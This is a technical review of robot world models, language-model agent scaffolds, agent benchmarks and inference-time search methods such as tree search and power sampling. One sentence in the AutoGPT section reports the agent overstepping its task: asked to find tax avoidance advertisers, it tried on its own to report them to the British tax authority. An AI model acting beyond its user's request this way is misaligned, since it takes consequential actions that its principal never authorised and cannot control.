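Robot world models often predict success for actions that fail. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of such models, includes a recording of a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton. The model under test generated a video of the robot lifting the carton successfully. *MiraBench* attributes this error to training mostly on successful attempts, which led the model to produce the usual outcome.

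Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often world models predict success for actions that fail. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early, and executed the altered versions to see which ones failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a world model further trained on the standard data gave 80% of the failing sequences a score above 0.5, where a high score is a prediction of success. A random success outscored a random failure only about half the time, so the score was useless for distinguishing successes from failures.

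After training on the altered sequences and their real outcomes, the share of failing sequences that the model scored highly fell to 30%, and a random success outscored a random failure 74% of the time. On a physical arm, the share of failing sequences for which the model predicted a success-like image fell from 90% to 33%. Ordinary failures from the robot's own attempts helped much less. With equal numbers of failures, the average gap between the scores of successful and failing actions was 0.124 with the altered sequences and 0.014 with ordinary failures. However, the retrained model wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful sequences, up from 31%, and the robot did not get better at its tasks.

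This looks like the mistake in the box game, where the records also contained only successes. Xu and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism, and there may be no hidden cause. A model can simply learn that attempts usually work, and its predictions may then depend little on the details of the action. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) reports a related weakness in a simulator of soft objects. When the researchers changed the command but kept the same starting state, the forecast changed far less than the real outcome did.

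This flaw is serious for a planner, which already tends to pick actions the model overrates. Fixing it also required more than watching, because someone had to carry out the altered actions and record what happened.

### Dreamer 4: practising inside a world model

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) tested how many recorded actions a model needs if it already has plenty of video. They used 2,541 hours of the video game Minecraft played by paid contractors, with every mouse movement and key press recorded. They trained several versions of their world model, Dreamer 4, on all of the video but gave most versions the actions for only part of it.

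The predicted images were scored on two standard measures of similarity to the real ones. On this scale, 0% is the accuracy of a model trained with no actions and 100% is that of a model trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, the model scored 53% on one measure and 75% on the other. With 100 hours, it scored 85% and 100%. In another test, the model received actions only from the game's ordinary landscape, but it still scored 76% and 80% on the same measures in two very different regions that it had seen only in unlabelled video. Most of what the model knew about the game therefore came from watching, and a small sample of actions taught it what the controls do.

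Unlike V-JEPA 2-AC, Dreamer 4 turns its predictor into an agent by training a policy with reinforcement learning inside the world model. The policy picks an action, the world model generates the next images, and a reward model scores them. This training involves no interaction with the real game.

The finished policy acts without searching, which makes long tasks practical. Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 actions, and V-JEPA 2-AC, which needs 16 seconds to choose each action, would take about 89 hours to choose 20,000. But a policy handles only the goals it has trained for, while a planner can switch goals as soon as it receives a new photograph. Training inside a world model also builds goal-directed behaviour into the network itself, instead of keeping the goal in outside code as a planner does.

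Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games after it had practised in the world model. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. Before practice, the rates were 16.9% and 0%. Practice made little difference to easier items such as the stone pickaxe, which the agent already made about 90% of the time.

The 100-hour result does not apply to this agent, which trained with the actions for all 2,541 hours. Its policy began as an imitation of the human players, and practice in the world model then improved it. A penalty kept the policy from straying too far from that imitation during practice, and a fixed list of 25 tasks guided the agent towards the diamond.

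Two design choices guard against the errors described above. The part of the network that predicts images is not given the agent's task, so its forecasts depend on the actions and not on the goal. When Hafner and colleagues trained the policy to imitate clips in which players completed a task, they trained the image predictions on an unselected sample. Otherwise the model might have learned to predict success too often.

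### Inferring actions from unlabelled video

Several groups have tried to infer the actions from the video itself. An earlier Minecraft project, OpenAI's VPT, trained a network on the contractors' recordings to guess which keys a player was pressing. The project used those guesses to label 270,000 hours of YouTube footage, then trained an agent to imitate the players.

In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) began by training two networks together on YouTube video, without any labelled actions. One takes two successive moments and produces a code, called a latent action, for what changed between them. The other predicts the next moment from the past and the code.

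Garrido and colleagues limited how much information the code could carry, because otherwise the model could put the entire next image into it. To check that this worked, they spliced unrelated videos together. The prediction error at least doubled at the cut, so the code was not just a copy of the next image. The codes also carried over between videos. When the researchers applied the codes from a video of a man walking left to a video of a flying ball, the ball stopped and moved left.

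A robot can't execute these codes, so Garrido and colleagues trained a small controller on DROID to translate robot commands into them. They could then plan with the same kind of sampling loop as V-JEPA 2-AC. On recorded clips of a moving arm, the total movement in their best model's plans differed from the recorded movement by 0.10 m on average, compared with 0.15 m for V-JEPA 2-AC and 0.05 m for the best specialised model. A version whose codes could carry too little information was off by 0.49 m. The test compared plans with recordings, and the task was only to move the arm to a position, so these results are weak evidence about handling objects.

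Planning directly in latent actions is harder. Garrido and colleagues called it an open problem, partly because randomly sampled latent actions often look nothing like the ones real video produces. The following month, *Olaf-World* (2026) still listed it as a next step. By June, *CLAW* (2026) described a system that learns latent actions and a world model from unlabelled video, and searches over sequences of those actions to reach a visual goal.

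Such plans can also depend on things the agent cannot control, because a latent action describes whatever changed. Garrido and colleagues' codes can represent a person walking into the room, so a planner that searches over them for the best way to get a table cleared could choose a plan in which somebody comes in and clears it. Translating from real commands rules out this kind of plan, but requires some recordings of a body whose commands are known.

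### Where the actions came from

The training data for these systems are full of people pursuing goals, so the systems support the case against filtering less strongly than they would if the data contained no such people.

Nearly a third of the samples in V-JEPA 2's first training stage came from HowTo100M, a collection of YouTube tutorials. Another quarter came from collections of people performing everyday actions and handling objects. Assran and colleagues also searched a larger pool of YouTube video for scenes resembling those in datasets of human activity. With a small classifier added, the trained model could predict a cook's next action one second ahead better than any previous system. The 62 hours of robot data came from people operating the arm by remote control and included both successes and failures. RoboJEPA's action data came from human operators or from robots already running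 a policy, and Dreamer 4's came from people playing a game.

Robots can learn goal-directed habits from video. In *VLA-JEPA* (2026), a robot model that had trained on videos of people opened its gripper and tried again after a failed grasp. Two models whose robot demonstrations contained no second attempts did not try again. The paper's explanation is that people in the videos often try again. If so, a model could still learn this habit from the videos even if every robot log were removed from the training data.

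V-JEPA 2-AC shows that a planner can work without a model that imitates the people in its data. The planner uses the recordings only for information about how the arm and the objects move, not to predict what the operator would do next. Random arm movements might supply some of the same information, but Assran and colleagues did not test that.

An agent that can practise needs less help from people. Hafner and colleagues note that an earlier version, Dreamer 3, learned to find diamonds from 1,400 hours of its own play without any human data, although its crafting controls were simpler. Like Veness and colleagues' agent, it could try actions and see the results, which a model that only watches cannot do.

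Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with video that has no people in it. A filter strict enough to remove them would also remove the tutorials and cooking videos. A model trained on the remaining footage, of things like clouds and rivers, would learn very little about what happens when a hand grasps a cup.

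## How does a loop make an agent of a language model?

In most agents built on language models, outside code gives the model a goal and a list of tools, prompts it to write the next action, runs that action and gives it the result. The model itself chooses the action by continuing a text in which somebody is working towards the goal, without comparing the predicted results of hundreds of possible actions as V-JEPA 2-AC's planner did.

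### Three trips around the loop

The scaffold for such an agent can be very short:

```
history = goal + tool descriptions + worked examples
repeat up to 50 times:
    reply  = model(history)
    action = parse(reply)
    if action is "finish":
        return the answer
    result  = run(action)
    history = history + reply + result
```

The model remembers nothing between calls, so the program sends it the whole history each time. The parser looks for a command in the reply, such as a search query or a piece of code, and `run` carries it out. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, control robots with nearly the same loop, using navigation and grasping as tools. ("Harness" is another word for scaffold.)

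*GAIA* (2023), a test of 466 questions for AI assistants, includes a question about a spreadsheet of restaurant sales. It asks for the total from food, leaving out drinks. Suppose the agent has one tool that runs Python code and another that submits an answer. The task could then take three cycles:

1. The prompt contains the question, the name of the file and descriptions of the two tools. The model writes code to open the file. The program runs the code and adds the column headings to the history: burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries, ice cream and soda.
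2. The prompt now includes those headings. The model writes code that adds up every column except soda. The program runs it and adds the result, 89706, to the history.
3. The model sees the total and submits $89,706.00. The program stops.

If the code in the second cycle had crashed, the program would have added the error message to the history instead, and the model could have used the third cycle to fix its mistake.

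Unlike Tallinn's master program, this loop has no code that scores predicted outcomes. The goal is a sentence in the prompt, and the system pursues it only as far as the model can predict what someone pursuing it would do next. This kind of agent should therefore depend more than a planner does on examples of goal-directed behaviour in its training data.

### ReAct: thinking between actions

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a language model write down its reasoning between actions. For their main tests they used PaLM-540B, a base model from Google, without training it further. They put one to six human-written worked examples in the prompt, and the model continued in the same style.

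The model receives a context $c_t=(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_t)$ of the observations and actions so far. It can output either an action from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions the environment accepts, or any piece of language from the set $\mathcal{L}$, which Yao and colleagues call a thought. A thought doesn't affect the environment, but it is added to the context, so the model can use it later.

Thoughts helped most on long tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, an agent might have to find a mug, heat it and put it on the counter. A task can involve more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 moves. Given two worked examples of the same type of task, the model completed an average of 57% of 134 new games across six prompts, and 71% with the best prompt. Without thoughts in the examples, its best result was 45%, because it lost track of where things were or failed to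 break the goal into parts. A specialised agent trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task reached 37%. On WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products, the model bought exactly the right item 40% of the time with thoughts and 30.1% without. Human experts did so 59.6% of the time.

On questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages, the loop scored 27.4%, slightly less than the 29.4% the same model scored by reasoning without looking anything up. Yao and colleagues examined 50 of the loop's failures. In 47% of them the model had reasoned badly, often by repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful.

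*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's success. It attributes the performance to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, and finds that small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, can disrupt it. Yao and colleagues kept the examples the same when they removed the thoughts, so the thoughts do seem to have mattered for PaLM-540B. But both papers are compatible with the view that the model needed a close example to follow. For the argument about filtering, ReAct is therefore good evidence that a loop can turn a base model into a modest agent, but weaker evidence that it can do so without human-written demonstrations in the prompt.

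### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

ReAct's prompts were tailored to each kind of task. In the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, hobbyists began sharing scaffolds that were supposed to work for any goal.

BabyAGI, by the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima, kept a list of tasks. The model carried out the first task, proposed new ones based on the result and reordered the list. The program stored results in a database and retrieved the relevant ones later, so the agent could use information that no longer fitted in the prompt. AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, had a similar memory and could also browse the web. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, write that a user gave it only a high-level goal, and that the model wrote out its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan before each action.

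Yang and colleagues tested AutoGPT on 50 WebShop purchases and the same 134 ALFWorld games, changing only the model inside it. They compared it with agents trained by imitation for each test.

| Agent | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| AutoGPT with Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| AutoGPT with Vicuna | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation-trained agent | 22.7% | 30.6% |

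The first four rows used the same scaffold, so the differences come from the models. Vicuna, a small open-weight model, scored zero on WebShop because it could not write replies in the format the parser required. GPT-4's result on ALFWorld is well below the 71% that PaLM-540B, an older model, reached with ReAct. Among other differences between the two set-ups, ReAct's prompt contained complete solutions, while AutoGPT's contained only examples of how to use the tools. Yang and colleagues suspected that this was why Claude and GPT-3.5 did badly.

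*GAIA* tested AutoGPT on questions that require web searches, files and calculations. AutoGPT running GPT-4 answered 14.4% of the easiest questions correctly, compared with 9.1% for GPT-4 alone. It got about one of the 245 middle-level questions right, fewer than GPT-4 alone, and none of the hardest. People scored 94%, 92% and 87% at the three levels. AutoGPT also took nearly eight minutes on an easy question, while GPT-4 alone took about eleven seconds. GPT-4 did better with tools when a person chose suitable plug-ins for it, answering 30.3% of the easy questions correctly. *GAIA* calls AutoGPT's results disappointing and suggests that the way it called GPT-4 may have been at fault.

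*AutoGen* (2023), which presents a rival scaffold, similarly reports that AutoGPT struggled with complicated rules and that it was hard to make it follow instructions for a set of browser tasks. AutoGPT could also do more than its user had asked. According to the essay *Scaffolded LLMs*, the tax lawyer Dan Neidle said he asked it to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, and it found some and then tried to report them to the British tax authority.

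### Why long tasks are hard

An agent that is usually right at each step can still be bad at long tasks. If every step has to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, an agent completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time, and at 99% per step it completes the task 82% of the time. To have an even chance of finishing a 200-step task, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.65% of the time.

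This calculation also explains why a moderate improvement in a model can look like a sudden change in what agents can do. An agent whose success rate per step rises from 95% to 99% finishes more than twice as many 20-step tasks.

The formula is too pessimistic when the agent can notice a mistake and try again. Wang and colleagues work out the effect for an agent that checks the result of every step and makes up to $k$ attempts at it. If the check gives the right verdict with probability $\alpha$, the chance that a step ends in a success that the check also approves is

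$$p^*=p\,\alpha\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r},\qquad r=p(1-\alpha)+(1-p)\,\alpha$$

where $r$ is the chance that the check calls for another attempt, rightly or wrongly. Take the agent that gets 95% of its steps right and allow it five attempts at each. With a perfect check, it completes a 20-step task almost every time. With a check that is right 90% of the time, it succeeds 89% of the time. If the check is no better than tossing a coin, the success rate falls to 19%, worse than the 36% it would get without checking anything, because the check throws out good work and lets bad work through.

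Agents that write software can check their work more easily, because a failed command returns an error message and a project often comes with tests. A robot gets no such signal when a cup slips out of its gripper, so Wang and colleagues treat reliable checking as the main problem in building a scaffold for robots.

Their formula assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. They argue that a good scaffold improves those odds by letting the model work out what went wrong and change its approach. But an agent can also do worse, as PaLM-540B did when it kept repeating a failed action. Some mistakes, such as sending the wrong email, can't be fixed by trying again.

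Agents often recover from errors. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and used a language model to search some of the logs for particular behaviours. On two benchmarks, one about writing scientific code and one about reproducing published results, agents almost always had at least one failed tool call, even when they solved the task. Across the three benchmarks in this analysis, runs in which an agent fixed an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Some of this correlation may arise because errors are easier to fix on easier tasks.

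*Prefix Executability* (2026) also finds a gap between how reliable an agent's steps are and how often it succeeds. An agent with a ReAct loop succeeded in 94% of the tasks on one benchmark but scored only 0.47 out of 1 on a measure of step reliability. Multiplying the reliabilities of its steps would have badly underestimated its success rate.

### Today's agents, with the model held fixed

Agents have improved a lot since AutoGPT. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent solves one if its changes to the code pass the project's hidden tests. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs submitted to the public leaderboard between October 2023 and September 2026. The weakest solved 0.4% of the problems and the best 79.2%. All but 27 of the problems were solved in at least one run. Developers decide which runs to submit, so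 79.2% is a minimum for what the best agents can do.

Both the models and the scaffolds changed over those three years, and one way to separate their effects is to run the same model in different scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects several such comparisons from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a scaffold with its own interface for editing code, and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Kapoor and colleagues found that scaffolds made for the task beat the general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on reproducing published research. Better scaffolds help partly by not obstructing the agent. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

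A scaffold can also supply something the model lacks, such as long-term memory. In *Harness as a Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, a simulated year of student life with 1,284 tasks in a row. The record of such a run is several times longer than the model can read at once, and 207 of the tasks depend on information from more than 50 tasks earlier. One scaffold let the model write code and hand work to copies of itself. With this scaffold, the model scored 73% on these tasks when the full record was stored as a variable in the code, where a new copy could search it for an old detail, and 39% when it wasn't. On a different benchmark that depended less on old information, the same change raised the score only from 71% to 74%.

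Adding a bare loop often helps much less. *Live API-Bench* (2025) tested whether models could call the right online services, both in a single attempt and in a ReAct loop of up to ten turns. The loop raised Qwen2.5-72B's completion rate from 6% to 14% on one set of tasks, from 16% to 17% on a second and from 47% to 49% on a third.

Small tests can exaggerate these effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 27 percentage points, but that is a difference of only four tasks, and a single run could vary by two tasks by chance.

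### Today's agents, with the scaffold held fixed

Bulut's analysis compares the two influences directly. It treats the chance that an agent solves a task as a contest between the agent's ability and the task's difficulty:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{solved})}{1-P(\text{solved})}=\mu_{\text{model}}+\gamma_{\text{scaffold}}+\delta_{\text{pair}}-b_{\text{task}}$$

The last term is the task's difficulty. The other three add up to ability, where $\delta$ is the part specific to one model in one scaffold. The statistical fit estimates how much each of them varies.

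Across all 166 runs, models account for 53% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 38% and particular pairings of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so these runs give little basis for separating the models' effect from the scaffolds'. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlap, the shares are 81%, 14% and 5%. These figures are rough, because this group has only ten models and ten scaffolds, and the range for the scaffolds' share is 2% to 39%. A second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, has much more overlap and gives 88%, 8% and 4%.

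If an average agent in the 35 runs solved a task half the time, a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise its chance of success to about 72%, and a model one standard deviation better would raise it to about 91%. How well a scaffold works can also depend on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result among these runs, 53%, with a scaffold from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of the problems with that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% with two others.

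*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion across many benchmarks. After adjusting for difficulty, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451 on the scoring scale, about five times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds.

*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, found the opposite. Moving one model, HY4, to a better scaffold raised the score by 11 points out of 100, while two swaps of the model within a scaffold raised it by only 5 or 6. This doesn't really conflict with the other results, because the share of the variation in scores that is due to models depends on how different the models are, and a leaderboard covering three years includes some very weak ones. Someone choosing between two recent models may gain more by improving the scaffold.

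Every agent in Bulut's data had a scaffold, since a model that can only write text can't run a test or edit a file. The 14% figure therefore describes the difference between working scaffolds, and none of these percentages measures how much a scaffold adds compared with having none.

It is also unclear whether the choice of scaffold matters less for better models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. By one measure of success, stronger models' scores varied much less between scaffolds (the correlation between a model's average score and its variation was −0.73), but this pattern disappeared under a stricter measure.

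### Models trained to act

Language models have become larger and better at prediction, and developers now also train them to be agents. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes training on trajectories that include tool calls, checks and corrected failures, so that the model learns to recover from mistakes as well as to act. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) surveys a broader shift from scaffolds that direct the model step by step to reinforcement learning that builds planning and tool use into the model.

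Developers have usually post-trained the models in current agents to act, so the agents' success doesn't clearly show what happens when someone wraps a pure predictor in a loop.

Experiments suggest that training makes a large difference. Yao and colleagues tried ReAct with two smaller versions of PaLM on the questions about Wikipedia. ReAct was the worst of four methods when the models had only examples in the prompt, but the best after they were fine-tuned on 3,000 successful trajectories. On this task, fine-tuning helped more than a roughly eightfold increase in model size. The fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat every result that the 62-billion version achieved from prompts alone, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model beat the prompted 540-billion one.

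*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026) kept the scaffold fixed and varied the training. In this scaffold, the model writes a plan, the scaffold retrieves candidate tools, and the model selects from them. After training for this procedure, a model with 1.7 billion parameters chose exactly the right set of tools 37.6% of the time. Llama-4-Maverick, a far larger model without that training, did so 10.1% of the time in the same scaffold and 30.6% of the time in one that suited it better, so part of what the small model had learned was how to work with one particular scaffold.

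This kind of training can take little compute if the aim is narrow. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave AI agents ten hours and a single graphics processor to post-train small models. One agent, aiming only to do well on a test of calling software functions, brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on that test. Google's own post-trained version, which was meant to be good at many things, scored 67%.

*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* found that an extra stage of training on agent data also helped. After identical post-training, a base model that had gone through this stage scored about 6 points higher on average than one that had not. The choice of post-training data still made a substantial difference to both models.

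The cleanest experiment would run a base model and its post-trained version in the same scaffold on the same long tasks, but no one appears to have published one. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) explain in *APTBench* that running base models on such tasks from start to finish isn't feasible, because they have trouble with complex instructions and long exchanges. The paper also shows that general knowledge poorly predicts agent performance. Six base models scored nearly the same on a broad knowledge test, but their post-trained versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

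Qin and colleagues test base models by cutting off the record of a successful run partway and asking the model to choose the next step of the plan from several options or to write the next command. The scores track how well models later perform as agents, which suggests that much of an agent's ability is present before post-training.

This also suggests a way to use a base model that can't keep to a format. Vicuna failed in AutoGPT because the parser couldn't read its replies, which doesn't show that it couldn't choose a good next action. A scaffold could give a base model a numbered list of actions and run the one to which it assigns the highest probability. But something has to put good actions on the list, whereas Qin and colleagues' multiple-choice questions always include the right answer. Their questions also start from the earlier steps of a successful run. A base model working on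 its own would have to continue from its own mistakes.

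## How much can search replace training?

A base model may sometimes write a good next action, but not reliably. Inference-time search is meant to compensate for this by using more computation after training. Outside code has the model generate many candidates, compares them and keeps the best. How well search can replace training depends on how often the model produces a good candidate and whether the code can identify it.

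### Repeated sampling

The simplest kind of search gives the model the same problem many times. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries. The scaffold then needs a verifier, a test or model that scores the candidates, to pick out a right answer. A software project's tests can do this for a bug fix. Without a verifier, the user gets 50 answers, of which two or three are probably right. Choosing the most common answer will fail if the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

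The verifier also has to be accurate. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the code stops at the first accepted answer. That answer is right 84% of the time. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, the figure falls to 34%, and allowing more tries doesn't raise it.

Checking answers can be expensive, for example when an expert has to read each one. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, 2025) generated a large batch of answers and checked only a varied selection, using the model's internal representations to measure how much the answers differed. With one 14-billion-parameter model, this made checking over 50% more efficient on four sets of maths and programming problems, but it didn't save any computation.

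Repeated sampling can partly make up for a weaker model. If removing agentic demonstrations cut the chance of success per try from 5% to 0.05%, a 92% chance of at least one success would take about 5,100 tries instead of 50. That is feasible with a fast automatic check. But if the chance per try fell to one in a trillion, no realistic number of tries would be enough.

### Tree search over text

Repeated sampling starts from scratch every time, so it throws away an attempt that gets nine steps right and the tenth wrong. Tree search builds on promising partial solutions instead.

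Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, used one language model both to judge possible steps and to predict their results. They mainly tested LLaMA-33B, a base model from Meta. One of their tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks into specified stacks. The search examines moves as follows:

1. Code lists the legal moves.
2. The model, with solved examples in its prompt, assigns each move a probability, which becomes part of the move's score.
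3. Given a different prompt, the same model describes how the blocks will stand after the move.
4. Code compares this description with the goal and raises the score for each condition met.

Monte Carlo tree search decides which sequences of moves to extend. No blocks move during the search, because the model predicts every arrangement.

This method solved an average of 64% of problems that needed two, four or six moves. The same model almost always failed when it wrote out its reasoning and then a plan. With search, it solved a third more problems than GPT-4 did without search. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such methods, takes this as a sign that search can substitute for a much larger model.

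The set-up is close to Tallinn's master program, because a base model makes the forecasts and code scores them against a goal. But Blocksworld is an easy case, because code can list the legal moves and count how many conditions a position meets. For problems where progress is harder to measure, Hao and colleagues suggest asking the model whether a step is correct and using the probability of "Yes" as the score, which makes the search depend on the model's judgement. The prompt also included solved examples, which served as a kind of demonstration.

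### How useful are the model's own forecasts?

When a model judges its own forecasts, they may give it no new information. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this in ALFWorld, the household text game that Yao and colleagues used for ReAct. At each of 1,590 decisions, a model rated four possible actions after reading either the actions alone, its own forecast of each action's result, or the true results. A separate planning program determined the best action. The table shows how often the model rated that action highest.

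| What the model read | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Its own forecast | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The models' own forecasts did not help, though accurate ones would have. The most important thing to predict was whether an action would work at all. Llama-8B had predicted success for 86% of the actions that failed, much like the robot world models that predicted success. The two larger models predicted failures better, but mostly for actions they had already rated lowest. Llama-8B did gain 5 points from reading Qwen-27B's forecasts, which contained knowledge it lacked.

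The result was different when Qwen-27B played 134 new games in full. It completed 81.3% without forecasts, 90.3% with its own forecasts and 88.8% with the true results. Yet when it forecast that it would find the object it needed, the object was there only 32% of the time. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place produced two-thirds of the gain. Chen and Chen conclude that the forecasts helped by restating the model's existing beliefs about each option.

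So a gain from looking ahead is weak evidence that a language model can predict the effects of its actions. These models had also been post-trained, and in the full games the prompt included two expert demonstrations, so the experiment doesn't show what a filtered base model could do.

### Power sampling

Search can also work without a goal, a verifier or any forecast of results. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used only the probabilities that a model assigns to its own text. Solutions with a higher overall probability tend to be correct more often, so they looked for a way to favour such solutions more strongly than ordinary sampling does. Their target is the power distribution:

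$$\pi_\alpha(x)=\frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}p(x')^\alpha}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of a whole answer $x$, and $\alpha$ is a number greater than 1. The sum runs over all possible answers and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Low-temperature sampling, a common shortcut, raises the probability of each token to a power as the model writes it, which gives a different result from sampling the power distribution. Suppose an answer can open in two ways. The first opening leads to one complete answer with probability 0.4, and the second leads to three with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha=2$, the power distribution squares the probability of each complete answer. The first opening gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second gets 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so the first has a 57% chance of being sampled. Low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the openings, 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6²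 = 0.36, so the second has a 69% chance. The model can therefore commit to an opening that leads to many answers but no very probable one.

Nobody can calculate the sum over all possible answers. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Their program writes an answer in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Add a block by sampling from the model at low temperature.
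2. Pick a random position in the text so far and have the model rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Accept the rewritten version with probability $A$, and otherwise keep the old one.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, go back to step 1.

The acceptance rule is

$$A=\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(x')^\alpha}{p(x)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

where $x$ is the current text, $x'$ is the rewritten one and $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. The second fraction corrects for the fact that the model proposes some versions more often than others. If the rewrites came from ordinary sampling, the program would accept every version that was more probable than the old one. With $\alpha=4$, the value Karan and Du used, it would accept a version half as probable one time in eight. Given enough rounds, the results converge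 on the power distribution.

### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on three benchmarks. MATH500 has 500 competition maths problems, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and the version of GPQA they used has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GRPO model was trained only on maths problems, so the other two benchmarks test how well the effects of that training carry over to other subjects.

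| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
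| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within 4 points of reinforcement learning on maths and science and beat it on programming. Low temperature alone usually produced more than half of the gain. The 60-point win with Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval is weak evidence, because reinforcement learning had made that model worse. Phi-3.5-mini's developer had also already trained it to follow instructions, so it was not a base model.

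Power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, where answers averaged 679 tokens. This multiple grows in proportion to answer length, so with the same settings, an answer ten times as long would need about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. A developer runs reinforcement learning once, but power sampling uses extra compute for every answer. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version that needs less compute and is about 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than standard sampling.

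Later work is less favourable. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that power sampling raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Their ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature, which left power sampling less room to improve the score. On AIME, a harder mathematics contest, power sampling did not consistently improve scores. Qwen3-8B solved 20.0% of the 2024 problems with ordinary sampling, 16.7% with power sampling and 26.7% after reinforcement learning.

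Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that the power distribution explains the gains. They found that, with a realistic amount of computation, power samplers don't converge on that distribution and in effect keep the most probable text they find. A simpler method has a similar effect by generating 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeping and copying the four most probable. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for a power sampler. When Talwar and colleagues trained the same model to match the power distribution more closely, its answers became uselessly short, because shorter texts have higher probabilities.

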